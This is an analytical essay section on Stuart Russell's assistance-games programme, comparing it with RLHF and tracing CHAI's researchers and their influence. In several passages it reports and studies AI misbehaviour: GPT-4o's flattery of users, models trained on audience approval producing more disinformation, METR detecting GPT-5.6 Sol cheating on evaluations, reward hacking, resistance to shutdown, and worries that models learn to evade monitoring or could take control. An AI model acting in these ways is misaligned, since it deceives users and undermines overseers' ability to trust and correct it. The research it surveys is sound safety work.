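There are reasons to count this work among the programme's results. Dragan co-wrote the 2016 paper and both empowerment papers, the first of which adapts the 2016 paper's notation. *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI safety research, lists both empowerment papers alongside "AssistanceZero". Ellis and colleagues themselves describe empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games, in which empowerment stands in for the human's reward.

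But the assistant no longer has a belief about θ or any reason to learn what a particular person wants. It maximises a fixed quantity that its designers chose, as in Russell's "standard model", although this quantity is probably safer than most. Ellis and colleagues also describe learning from human preferences as a special case of assistance games, much as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. By that standard, RLHF, which is used to train most of the chatbots that Russell has criticised for years, could also count as part of the programme.

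## What language models trained on feedback show

Assistance games had little influence on most chatbots, but we can still use chatbots' behaviour to test what each side of the argument expected. Russell expected a system trained on a fixed proxy for human preferences to exploit that proxy and resist interruption. Researchers who set the framework aside expected feedback training to produce usable assistants without explicit uncertainty about reward. Both could be right, since a model can be useful most of the time and still sometimes exploit its proxy.

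Proponents of assistance games make three claims that need different evidence. The first is that systems trained on feedback exploit whatever measure their developers reward. The second is that this happens because the objective is fixed, rather than because the system imitates people or learns from poor labels. The third is that an assistance game would have prevented it. The first claim now has a lot of support and the evidence on the second is mixed, but nobody seems to have tested the third on a language model.

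### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

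Changing the weights can do this even if every signal stays the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If clicks count for 20%, the honest reply wins 0.74 to 0.64. If they count for half, the flattering reply wins 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering reply scores higher whenever clicks count for more than 40%.

Users' liking for agreeable answers, which had probably distorted the training, also helped the update pass its final test before release, a trial with a small group of users. They seemed to like the update, and the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' positive response.

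This is strong evidence for the diagnosis but weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI had trained earlier versions of GPT-4o in broadly the same way and they flattered people less. A better fixed objective might have been enough. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This suggests that the reward covered too short a period, which a developer could lengthen without making the model uncertain about anything.

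A proponent could answer that OpenAI found out its objective was wrong only after the release, and that its staff then did the job an assistance game gives to the assistant. Over a weekend, they looked at early usage and users' reactions, concluded that approval had been a poor guide, and changed the system.

### Whether better labels would help

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that the flattery comes from careless labelling, which more careful labellers could fix. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, talking to a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. Participants still rated its answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use it again.

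These ratings were sincere, so checking for sloppy work would not have corrected them. Imitation doesn't easily explain the result either, since a model that copied the people in the comparison would have agreed with users about as often as those people did. Models learn from a far wider range of text, though, so this doesn't rule imitation out. The more likely problem is that training rewarded approval, which is different from benefit.

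Batu El and colleagues at Stanford tested the effect of such a reward more directly. IBM's *When AI competes, truth may become a bargaining chip* describes their simulations of selling, election campaigning and social media. Two language models each wrote a text from the same starting material, such as a product description or a candidate's biography. A simulated audience, run by GPT-4o mini, read both and picked a winner. The researchers then trained the models on the winning texts, and in one version also on the audience's written reasons for its choice.

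| Setting | Gain in success | Change in misleading content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive claims rose by 14% |
| Elections | 4.9% | Disinformation rose by 22.3% |
| Social media | 7.5% | Disinformation rose by 188.6% |

The researchers had told the models to stick to the facts. They compared the models before and after training, so the increase is unlikely to come from anything the models had learned earlier. But these are relative changes, and an increase of 188.6% could mean a rise from 1% of posts to about 3%, or from 20% to 58%. The audience was also a language model with no evident way to check claims. An audience that could check them might have rewarded accuracy, and the same training would then have made the models more honest.

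### A score that depends on how one counts cheating

Developers also reward models for passing automatic tests, and exploitation of these tests is easier to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried in June 2026 to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up, and its estimate depended on how it treated those attempts.

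| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the figures robust. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation that the model cheated on tasks.

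METR cautions that a model's instructions, including the exact wording of a task, can affect how often it cheats, so clearer rules might eliminate some of the behaviour. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch something worse. It would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. This makes any proposed remedy, including an assistance game, harder to judge, because detected cheating can also fall when a model gets better at hiding it.

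An experiment at Anthropic comes closer to identifying the cause. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, in which tasks were faulty or impossible. The model, which they called "Hacker Opus", readily cheated on benchmarks, but it was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it would still refuse to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

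Rewards can therefore teach a model to cheat, whatever it learned from human text beforehand. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model cheated because the objective was fixed or because it was badly designed. Repairing the faulty tasks might prevent the cheating, even though their scores would still be fixed. Russell's argument depends on the stronger claim that people can't repair enough of these tasks.

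Training a model to imitate examples can also make it harmful, even without rewards. In 2025, Betley, Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model on examples of insecure code. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model then gave dangerous advice to bored users and suggested violence and theft as ways to make money. The researchers had trained it only to copy examples, so rewards do not explain the whole problem.

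Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026) describes a repair that keeps the fixed objective. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. After ordinary training, the models looked at the file almost every time. Goodfire then added a "probe", which detects activity in the network that corresponds to concepts such as cheating, and used its signal as part of the reward. The company says this sharply reduces cheating and, in early tests, could also reduce flattery. It has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. A capable model might learn to satisfy the probe in the wrong way, as it might with other measures, but if the method works at full size, developers will have less need for a completely different framework.

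### Christiano's view of the method he helped invent

Paul Christiano, who was lead author on the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons, has become a prominent critic of relying on this method. In October 2026 he told reporters that RLHF was "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026). He said it was unclear which alternatives would work, or when. He put the chance of success for his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, closer to 10% than 50%.

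He went further in three lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, saying that there was a high risk of AI systems taking control from people within three years. He put the chance at about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion. His estimates had changed quickly. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) ("A member of OpenAI's board warned of a high risk"), in September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. In a November podcast interview, he said that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%.

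Christiano's explanation resembles Russell's diagnosis. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), paraphrases him as saying that models will by default come to want high scores in training and carry this over into the real world. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says in the summary that opens the text of the lectures he and Christiano published that models "increasingly cheat, lie, and even manipulate humans" to get those scores. He adds that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the available fixes is reliable yet.

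Christiano knows the method as well as anyone, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke only for himself. His main example was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a security evaluation, which he thinks shows roughly how a larger loss of control could happen. He told reporters that this and similar events had so far caused "very small-scale harms". His view that such events could lead to a takeover is a forecast, and someone can accept everything he says about current training and still think a takeover unlikely. Hacker Opus's misconduct mostly stayed within graded tasks, which gives some support to that doubt.

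Christiano wants developers to slow down while they improve security, governance and risk management. He doesn't propose assistance games, Russell's remedy, though he had seen the connection to them as early as 2017. His testimony is good evidence that RLHF has the flaw Russell predicted, but it doesn't show that Russell has the solution.

The prediction about interruption has less support. Some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in laboratory tests, but researchers dispute whether the models were trying to keep running or had received ambiguous instructions about whether to finish their task. Russell himself told Sinha that models get a desire to survive from imitating humans. If he is right, replacing the reward used in later training might not remove that desire.

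### Whether assistants ask

Feedback training has clearly produced useful assistants, as some people expected. BetaKit reported that Geoffrey Hinton, introducing Christiano to reporters, said RLHF had made it possible to release today's chatbots to the public. A harder test is whether feedback training also teaches assistants to ask when they don't know what someone wants.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied records of conversations and found that language models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Early misunderstandings also predicted later breakdowns in the conversation.

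Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can lower performance in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time, as people often do when they haven't worked out everything they need. Across fifteen models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. The models tended to guess the missing details, commit to an early answer and then fail to recover when new information contradicted it.

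An assistant with a proper belief about the user's goal would not behave like this, but the experiment can't show whether the models lacked such a belief or had little training on this kind of conversation.

Research on abstaining shows how much can depend on the scoring. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model that is 5% sure does better by answering. The paper proposes a penalty for mistakes. To make a model answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer should lose

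$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points. For a threshold of 75%, that is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, and should say that it doesn't know.

OpenAI published results for two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. Counting only correct answers can be misleading, since it makes o4-mini look slightly better even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

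*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covered twenty data sets of questions that were unanswerable, underspecified or based on false premises. It found that training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at recognising when they should not answer. Later models may do better.

The proposed scoring rule is a fixed objective, but it would reward a model for answering "I don't know". This counts against the broad claim that only uncertainty about the reward can make a machine cautious. However, the rule addresses uncertainty about facts. A model can have every fact about a city and still lack information about whether its user would rather see the museum or the beach. A penalty for wrong answers helps with this only if somebody knows which answer was wrong for that user.

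### Training a model to ask

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained for this kind of uncertainty in *CollabLLM*. They blamed passive assistants on rewards that look only at the next response, the same limitation that affected InstructGPT. Their method scores a response by what it leads to:

1. The model writes several possible responses to a conversation.
2. For each one, another language model plays the user, whose goal it knows, and the conversation continues for a few turns.
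3. A scoring system rates the resulting conversations on whether they achieved the goal, how much the user had to read and how well the assistant engaged with the user.
4. The average rating becomes the reward for the original response.

Suppose a man asks an assistant for a letter without saying whether it should be formal or casual. A letter in the right style at the first attempt is worth 1, one written after asking him is worth 0.9, and one written in the wrong style and then corrected is worth 0.6. If the two styles are equally likely, guessing is worth 0.8 on average, so the assistant should ask. If it is 80% sure that he wants a formal letter, guessing formal is worth 0.92 on average, so it should start writing.

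Wu and colleagues applied the method to a model with eight billion parameters and tested it on writing documents, coding and mathematics. On average, the trained model performed 18.5% better on the tasks than the alternatives, and language models that judged the conversations rated its interactivity 46.3% higher. In a study with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on roughly half of the ambiguous questions, while the original model rarely did.

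Both sides can cite this result as support. The set-up closely resembles the conversational assistance game that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, and it produced the behaviour their theory predicts. But the assistant has no explicit belief about the goal, and ordinary feedback training was enough to produce the behaviour once the reward covered more of the conversation.

The result is harder to interpret than it looks, because part of the reward came from a judge that directly favoured interaction, and the model may have asked some of its questions because they raised the judge's score. People also spent less time, so the questions can't have been mostly a nuisance. But satisfaction is a form of approval, and OpenAI's update shows why it matters to measure something else too. None of the tests examined whether the model would resist correction or exploit a faulty score.

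### An experiment that would test the remedy

ERR reported Russell's claim that an uncertain assistant would not flatter people. Whether this is true depends on how the assistant interprets their approval. Suppose an assistant praises a business plan and its owner clicks the thumbs-up. She would click 95% of the time if the praise was good for her, and 85% of the time if it was bad for her, because people like praise. An assistant that knows these figures and starts at even odds should raise its probability that the praise was good for her from 50% to only 53%. If it wrongly believes that she would click just 10% of the time when the praise was bad for her, it will raise that probability to 90%.

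So an assistance game could have either prevented or reproduced the flattery of April 2025. To prevent it, OpenAI would have needed a good model of how users' approval relates to their benefit, but it could also have used such a model to correct an ordinary reward. The case for assistance games is strongest if keeping uncertainty about the reward helps even when that model is partly wrong.

A fair experiment would start with copies of one pretrained language model and give each the same human feedback and the same amount of computation. It would compare four kinds of training:

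- ordinary RLHF, with a reward for each response;
- the same method with rewards for whole conversations, as in *CollabLLM*;
- an assistance game in which the assistant treats approval as evidence of the user's goal;
- the same assistance game with a deliberately wrong model of human approval.

Without the whole-conversation version, nobody could tell whether an advantage came from uncertainty about the goal or just from looking further ahead.

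Each user would write down a goal before the conversation, and independent judges would later check whether she had achieved it. Some tasks would contain a tempting shortcut. For example, the assistant could leave out a serious flaw in a business plan that the user doesn't want to hear about, or write a program that passes the visible tests but doesn't work. The researchers would record how often the assistant took the shortcut, how often it asked the user questions, how much time she spent and whether it stopped when she told it to. They would use kinds of task that were not in training and hidden checks that did not affect the reward, so that an assistant could not do well merely by learning to avoid familiar shortcuts.

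The experiment need not be enormous. If ordinary training led to shortcuts in 20% of tasks and an assistance game halved that rate, testing each method on about 200 independent tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Training would take the most work, because researchers would have to find a workable way to represent a belief over goals that people express in language. The final tests should also use real people, since unrealistic simulated humans produced worse assistants in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiments.

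If the assistance game took fewer shortcuts than whole-conversation training and was just as useful, that would be the first direct evidence from language models for Russell's remedy. If the two did equally well, developers could get the same benefit without building a system that maintains a belief about what people want. If the assistance game lost its advantage as soon as its model of approval was wrong, it would have the weakness its critics predicted, since nobody yet has a reliable model of when people's approval can be trusted.

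## Influence through researchers and ideas

No leading chatbot is known to be an assistance game, but the programme may still have changed how chatbot developers think. Similar ideas alone can't establish this, because people often reach them independently. Better evidence would be a citation that a later argument depends on, a researcher's own account of what influenced them, or a record tracing a product feature to the programme. Christiano and colleagues' remark that their 2017 method could be seen as an instance of the 2016 game does not meet this standard, because their method would have been the same without it.

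*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early and widely read list of research problems, suggests cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as one way to keep a machine from causing harmful side effects. It adds that the idea might also keep the machine from blocking a person who wants to shut it down. The discussion takes up only a few lines of a long paper, and most of the paper does not depend on it.

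### A centre with several agendas

Outsiders often treated CHAI and assistance games as the same thing. In an online discussion around 2020, one participant reported meeting people who mistakenly thought of CHAI as the "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning lab". Rohin Shah, then at CHAI, agreed that they were wrong. He said that Russell talked most about assistance games, but others at CHAI worked on different problems, especially situations with several people or several AI systems.

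Shah was excited about having a formal way to describe assistance over many steps, but he regarded the algorithm and teaching results in the paper that introduced it as examples of what the formalism could do. He didn't think they addressed the core of the alignment problem, and he believed that most of CHAI agreed. When critics objected that people are not the idealized agents the theory assumes, he replied that this would be a fair criticism of a plan to run the optimal strategies literally, but that the approach could probably do without the assumption.

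Lawrence Chan estimated in 2022 that less than an eighth of CHAI's people worked on assistance games, which would mean at most five of its roughly forty researchers. He thought about three times as many worked on learning human values in some form. This was one student's guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even ten people would have been a minority.

CHAI's staff directory, *Our People*, shows how varied the other work was. Emma Pierson studies inequality and healthcare, and Jonathan Stray designs recommendation systems for news. Justin Svegliato builds machines that comply with different ethical theories, and Brian Judge studies the politics of AI regulation. Some projects were closer to Russell's programme but did not use assistance games. Khanh Nguyen, for example, developed ways for a machine to learn to ask questions based on its own uncertainty.

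The directory lists 22 alumni. Five had gone to Google DeepMind or OpenAI, five had become professors and five worked at AI safety non-profits. Some entries are years out of date, so these numbers are approximate. Only three of the 22 entries mention cooperative inverse reinforcement learning by name. Dan Hendrycks, who went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, is part of CHAI's record, but his entry describes work on how models perform in unfamiliar situations and doesn't connect it with assistance games.

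### Where the researchers went

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an associate professor at MIT (Boston University profile, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*), still works on the framework, though it is now a small part of his work. His Algorithmic Alignment Group lists eight papers for 2025, on subjects that include deepfakes, AI policy and tampering with models. One of them is *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025).

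That paper addresses a practical obstacle to using assistance games in conversation. In earlier games, the designer fixed the set of possible rewards in advance, but nobody can list everything a shopper might want. Ma and colleagues instead use a language model to propose goals in words as the conversation goes on. The model then simulates people with different goals, which lets the assistant estimate how likely each goal is.

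Suppose the assistant considers "cook a vegetarian dinner" and "spend as little as possible" equally likely, and the shopper says "no chicken". If a vegetarian cook would say this 60% of the time and a thrifty shopper 20% of the time, the assistant should give the vegetarian dinner a 75% probability. In simulated shopping and household tasks, the method did better than a system that did not explicitly track goals. The users were also simulated, and the experiments did not test whether such an assistant would flatter people or accept being switched off.

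Jaime Fisac directs the Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton. He mostly studies how robots can learn and share space with people without causing accidents, and he has extended this work to harm from AI systems in dialogue. His July 2026 paper with Lazarski, which proved the limits of literal inference, uses the original game with few changes.

Anca Dragan is director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and an associate professor at Berkeley, according to *Anca Dragan*, a profile by the research non-profit FAR.AI. She co-wrote "AssistanceZero", which uses the full framework, and both papers on empowerment, which adapt it. One of the founders therefore kept developing the idea after it had lost ground to RLHF, but this does not show that Google DeepMind uses it.

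Scott Emmons and Micah Carroll each changed one of the game's assumptions and then moved on to other problems. Emmons did his doctorate at CHAI under Russell and then worked at Google DeepMind. ML Anthology's *Emmons, Scott* lists his 2025 conference papers on assistance games and off-switch games in which each side has private information. According to *Scott Emmons*, from the safety research training programme MATS, the topics he now offers students include automatic auditing and whether overseers can monitor a model's written reasoning.

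Carroll studied how AI systems change people's preferences, and he replaced the fixed θ of the original game with one that the assistant can influence. He also co-wrote "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment", which rejects preferences as the target of alignment. According to MATS's *Micah Carroll*, he is on leave from his doctorate to work on OpenAI's safety team, where he is interested in deception, the oversight of capable systems and ways to monitor them. These subjects still concern how people can tell whether a machine is serving them, but none requires an assistance game.

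Smitha Milli, who studied when robots should obey, is now a research scientist at Meta. Milli studies how systems such as social media feeds affect their users, and how to write objectives that serve those users better. According to Foresight Institute's *Smitha Milli*, Milli also works on the collective governance of AI, an issue that doesn't arise in the 2016 game because it has only one human. Adam Gleave wrote his doctorate on specifying and comparing rewards, and founded FAR.AI. Neither researcher now works mainly on assistance games.

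Shah and Chan stopped working with the framework after explaining in public why they found it hard to use. Shah is head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, according to a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, whose host called him one of the more influential people to come out of the field. Chan, who works at METR, wrote in 2026 that his paper on people who are still learning what they like had influenced mainly himself. It taught him how to do research and probably helped him get into graduate school, and the charts in his METR publications still look like the ones he made for it.

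Several of these people now hold senior posts, so the centre trained researchers whom laboratories and universities wanted. Work on the framework itself has spread less. The catalogue entry *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists five recent outputs, and Dragan or Russell co-wrote four of them.

### The written reward as a proxy

The theory of proxies, rewards that stand in for what someone really wants, is a better example of intellectual influence. "Inverse Reward Design" treated the written reward as evidence about the true one. In "Consequences of Misaligned AI" (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked what happens when a machine simply maximises the written reward. They proved that the machine takes resources from everything the reward leaves out, which is the theorem on incomplete incentives that also appears in Hadfield-Menell's thesis.

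The theorem describes where unlimited optimisation ends, but a company that has optimised its news feed a little needs to know whether it has already gone too far. Laidlaw (2025) presented a way to answer this in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk based on "Correlated Proxies", his paper with Shivam Singhal and Dragan. The definition starts from some ordinary behaviour, such as the feed the company already runs, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together. Reward hacking happens when a system optimises the proxy and achieves less true reward than the ordinary behaviour did.

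Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the ordinary behaviour, and measure gains in standard deviations. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where χ² measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the old and is zero if nothing has changed. The square root is the most that the proxy could have gained from the part of it that has nothing to do with the true reward.

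Suppose clicks have a correlation of 0.6 with the value of a news feed to its readers, and a new feed raises clicks by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.21, readers gain at least (1 − 0.88)/0.6, or 0.2 standard deviations. If the new feed differs much more from the old one, and χ² is 4, the lower limit falls to (1 − 1.6)/0.6, or −1, so readers may be worse off despite the same rise in clicks.

This suggests maximising the proxy while penalising distance from the ordinary behaviour, which is roughly what RLHF already does. RLHF usually measures that distance by comparing the probabilities of the model's choices, whereas Laidlaw and his co-authors compare how often each situation and action occurs. They reported that their method worked better than existing ones in realistic simulations.

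The work accepts the programme's account of the problem but doesn't use its solution. The machine has no belief about θ and never asks people questions. The designers have to supply ordinary behaviour that is acceptable, and to use the bound they also need to know r, so they must measure the true reward at least some of the time. This is much easier than specifying a prior over everything people might want, and it fits the way companies already train models.

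### A kitchen for testing teamwork

The programme's clearest contribution to other people's research is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). The machine was given the goal of delivering soup from the start.

Even when the goal is known, a machine needs some information about its partner. Two people who must both say "heads" or both say "tails" will probably match. A machine that has to succeed with every possible partner can't guarantee better than even odds, because some partners always say "heads" and others always say "tails". Carroll and colleagues therefore recorded people playing Overcooked, trained a model to imitate them, and then trained an agent to play with that model. The agent did better with real people than agents that had trained only with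 copies of themselves.

Shah said at the time that this kind of work was necessary for assistance games but probably worth doing anyway. He expected its main benefit to come from other researchers finding and fixing problems sooner, so he and Carroll spent a lot of time cleaning up the code and making the environment easy to use. He also said he wouldn't be too surprised if people used the environment for something else.

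Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind also used the cooking game Overcooked in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained an agent with many artificial partners, including early versions that were still clumsy, so that it learned to cope with different levels of skill. It worked better with people than an agent trained by Carroll and colleagues' method, which used a partner that imitated people.

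This is the strongest kind of influence, since the later paper relied on earlier work for both its test and the method it improved on. But its results count against one of the original conclusions, because a varied set of artificial partners turned out to be a good substitute for recordings of people. The paper also concerns only half of an assistance game, since an agent can become an excellent partner in Overcooked without learning what anyone wants.

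### Rules about asking and accepting correction

Google DeepMind's plan for very capable systems has the closest personal connection to the programme. Shah is the first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), and Dragan and Emmons are co-authors. The plan has two lines of defence against a system that acts contrary to its developers' wishes. The first aims to train the model well, with other AI systems helping people judge its work. The second is to monitor the model and restrict its access, to limit the harm if the training fails.

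In this plan, estimates of a model's uncertainty can strengthen the other defences, for instance by picking out cases that deserve a closer look. In an assistance game, uncertainty would also be the model's reason for letting people stop it, but it does not have that role here. The idea of having AI systems help people judge other AI systems owes more to proposals that Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and others made at OpenAI in 2018. Ideas could have travelled from Berkeley to the plan through the people who wrote it, but its main defences came from elsewhere.

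OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The 2025 versions tell a model to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking the user. If someone says "tidy up my folder", the model might sort the files without asking but check before deleting any. An agent in an assistance game would do the same for the same reason. By late 2025 the document also listed avoiding shutdown among the aims that a model must not adopt for itself, a direct prohibition that doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty.

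OpenAI said it based the first version on documents it was already using and on its own research and experience. It didn't credit assistance games, and the similarity on when to ask isn't enough to show that they influenced that version.

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request and to seek clarification when it is really ambiguous. Claude may voice disagreement with a correction, but it should not lie or sabotage anything to escape legitimate oversight. Anthropic's reason is that imperfect training may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone, including Claude, noticing.

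So far, Russell could agree with all of it. But Anthropic also wants Claude to keep this commitment whether or not it doubts its own judgement, and so to cooperate even where a confident assistant in the off-switch game would stop deferring. Soares and colleagues wanted this kind of cooperation in 2015. The constitution doesn't credit assistance games either.

Some influence would leave no trace in such documents. Chan wrote in 2022 that he saw the off-switch argument as an explanation of why people want machines to be correctable, not as an algorithm anyone should build. Someone who learned the argument that way might write a rule about shutdown without mentioning a game or a probability. The rule could count as evidence of influence only if that person said it came from the argument.

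### What would probably have happened anyway

Researchers would almost certainly have worried about proxies even without the Berkeley programme. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control, and Wiener's bottle factory example is older still. In June 2016, the month the first paper on the cooperative game appeared, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discussed machines that exploit their rewards. The programme added theorems about when proxies fail, which might have taken others years longer to prove.

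The idea that a machine should ask when it is unsure of a person's goal predates assistance games. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft described LookOut, a program that read a user's e-mail and estimated the probability that she wanted to arrange a meeting. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar, whichever had the highest expected value. This calculation is very close to the one in OpenAI's rule. However, Horvitz did not model the user as acting to teach the program, and he was not trying to explain why a machine should let someone switch it off.

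Work on cooperation with unfamiliar partners had other sources. Peter Stone and co-workers set out the problem of "ad hoc" teamwork in 2010. In early 2019, months before the Overcooked paper, researchers at DeepMind and Google proposed the card game Hanabi as a test of cooperation. Without Overcooked, researchers would probably have used another game.

Correction also had its own literature. Soares and colleagues published their definition of corrigibility before the off-switch game existed. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning algorithms can be interrupted repeatedly without learning to avoid interruption. Neither paper gave a machine a positive reason to keep its off switch working. The off-switch argument has the fewest obvious substitutes of any part of the programme, although it follows so directly from the value of information that someone else might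 well have found it.

It is harder to judge what people would have done without CHAI. Shah began his doctorate in 2014 on programs that write other programs, and joined CHAI in his fourth year, already convinced that safety mattered. Steven Wang, a research engineer at the centre, traces his interest to a career guide from 80,000 Hours. CHAI gave them advisers, colleagues and a way to work on safety at a leading university, though it wasn't what persuaded either of them to care about the problem. Open Philanthropy had hoped in 2016 to fund this kind of support, which would have been useful to Shah even if he had seen little value in assistance games.
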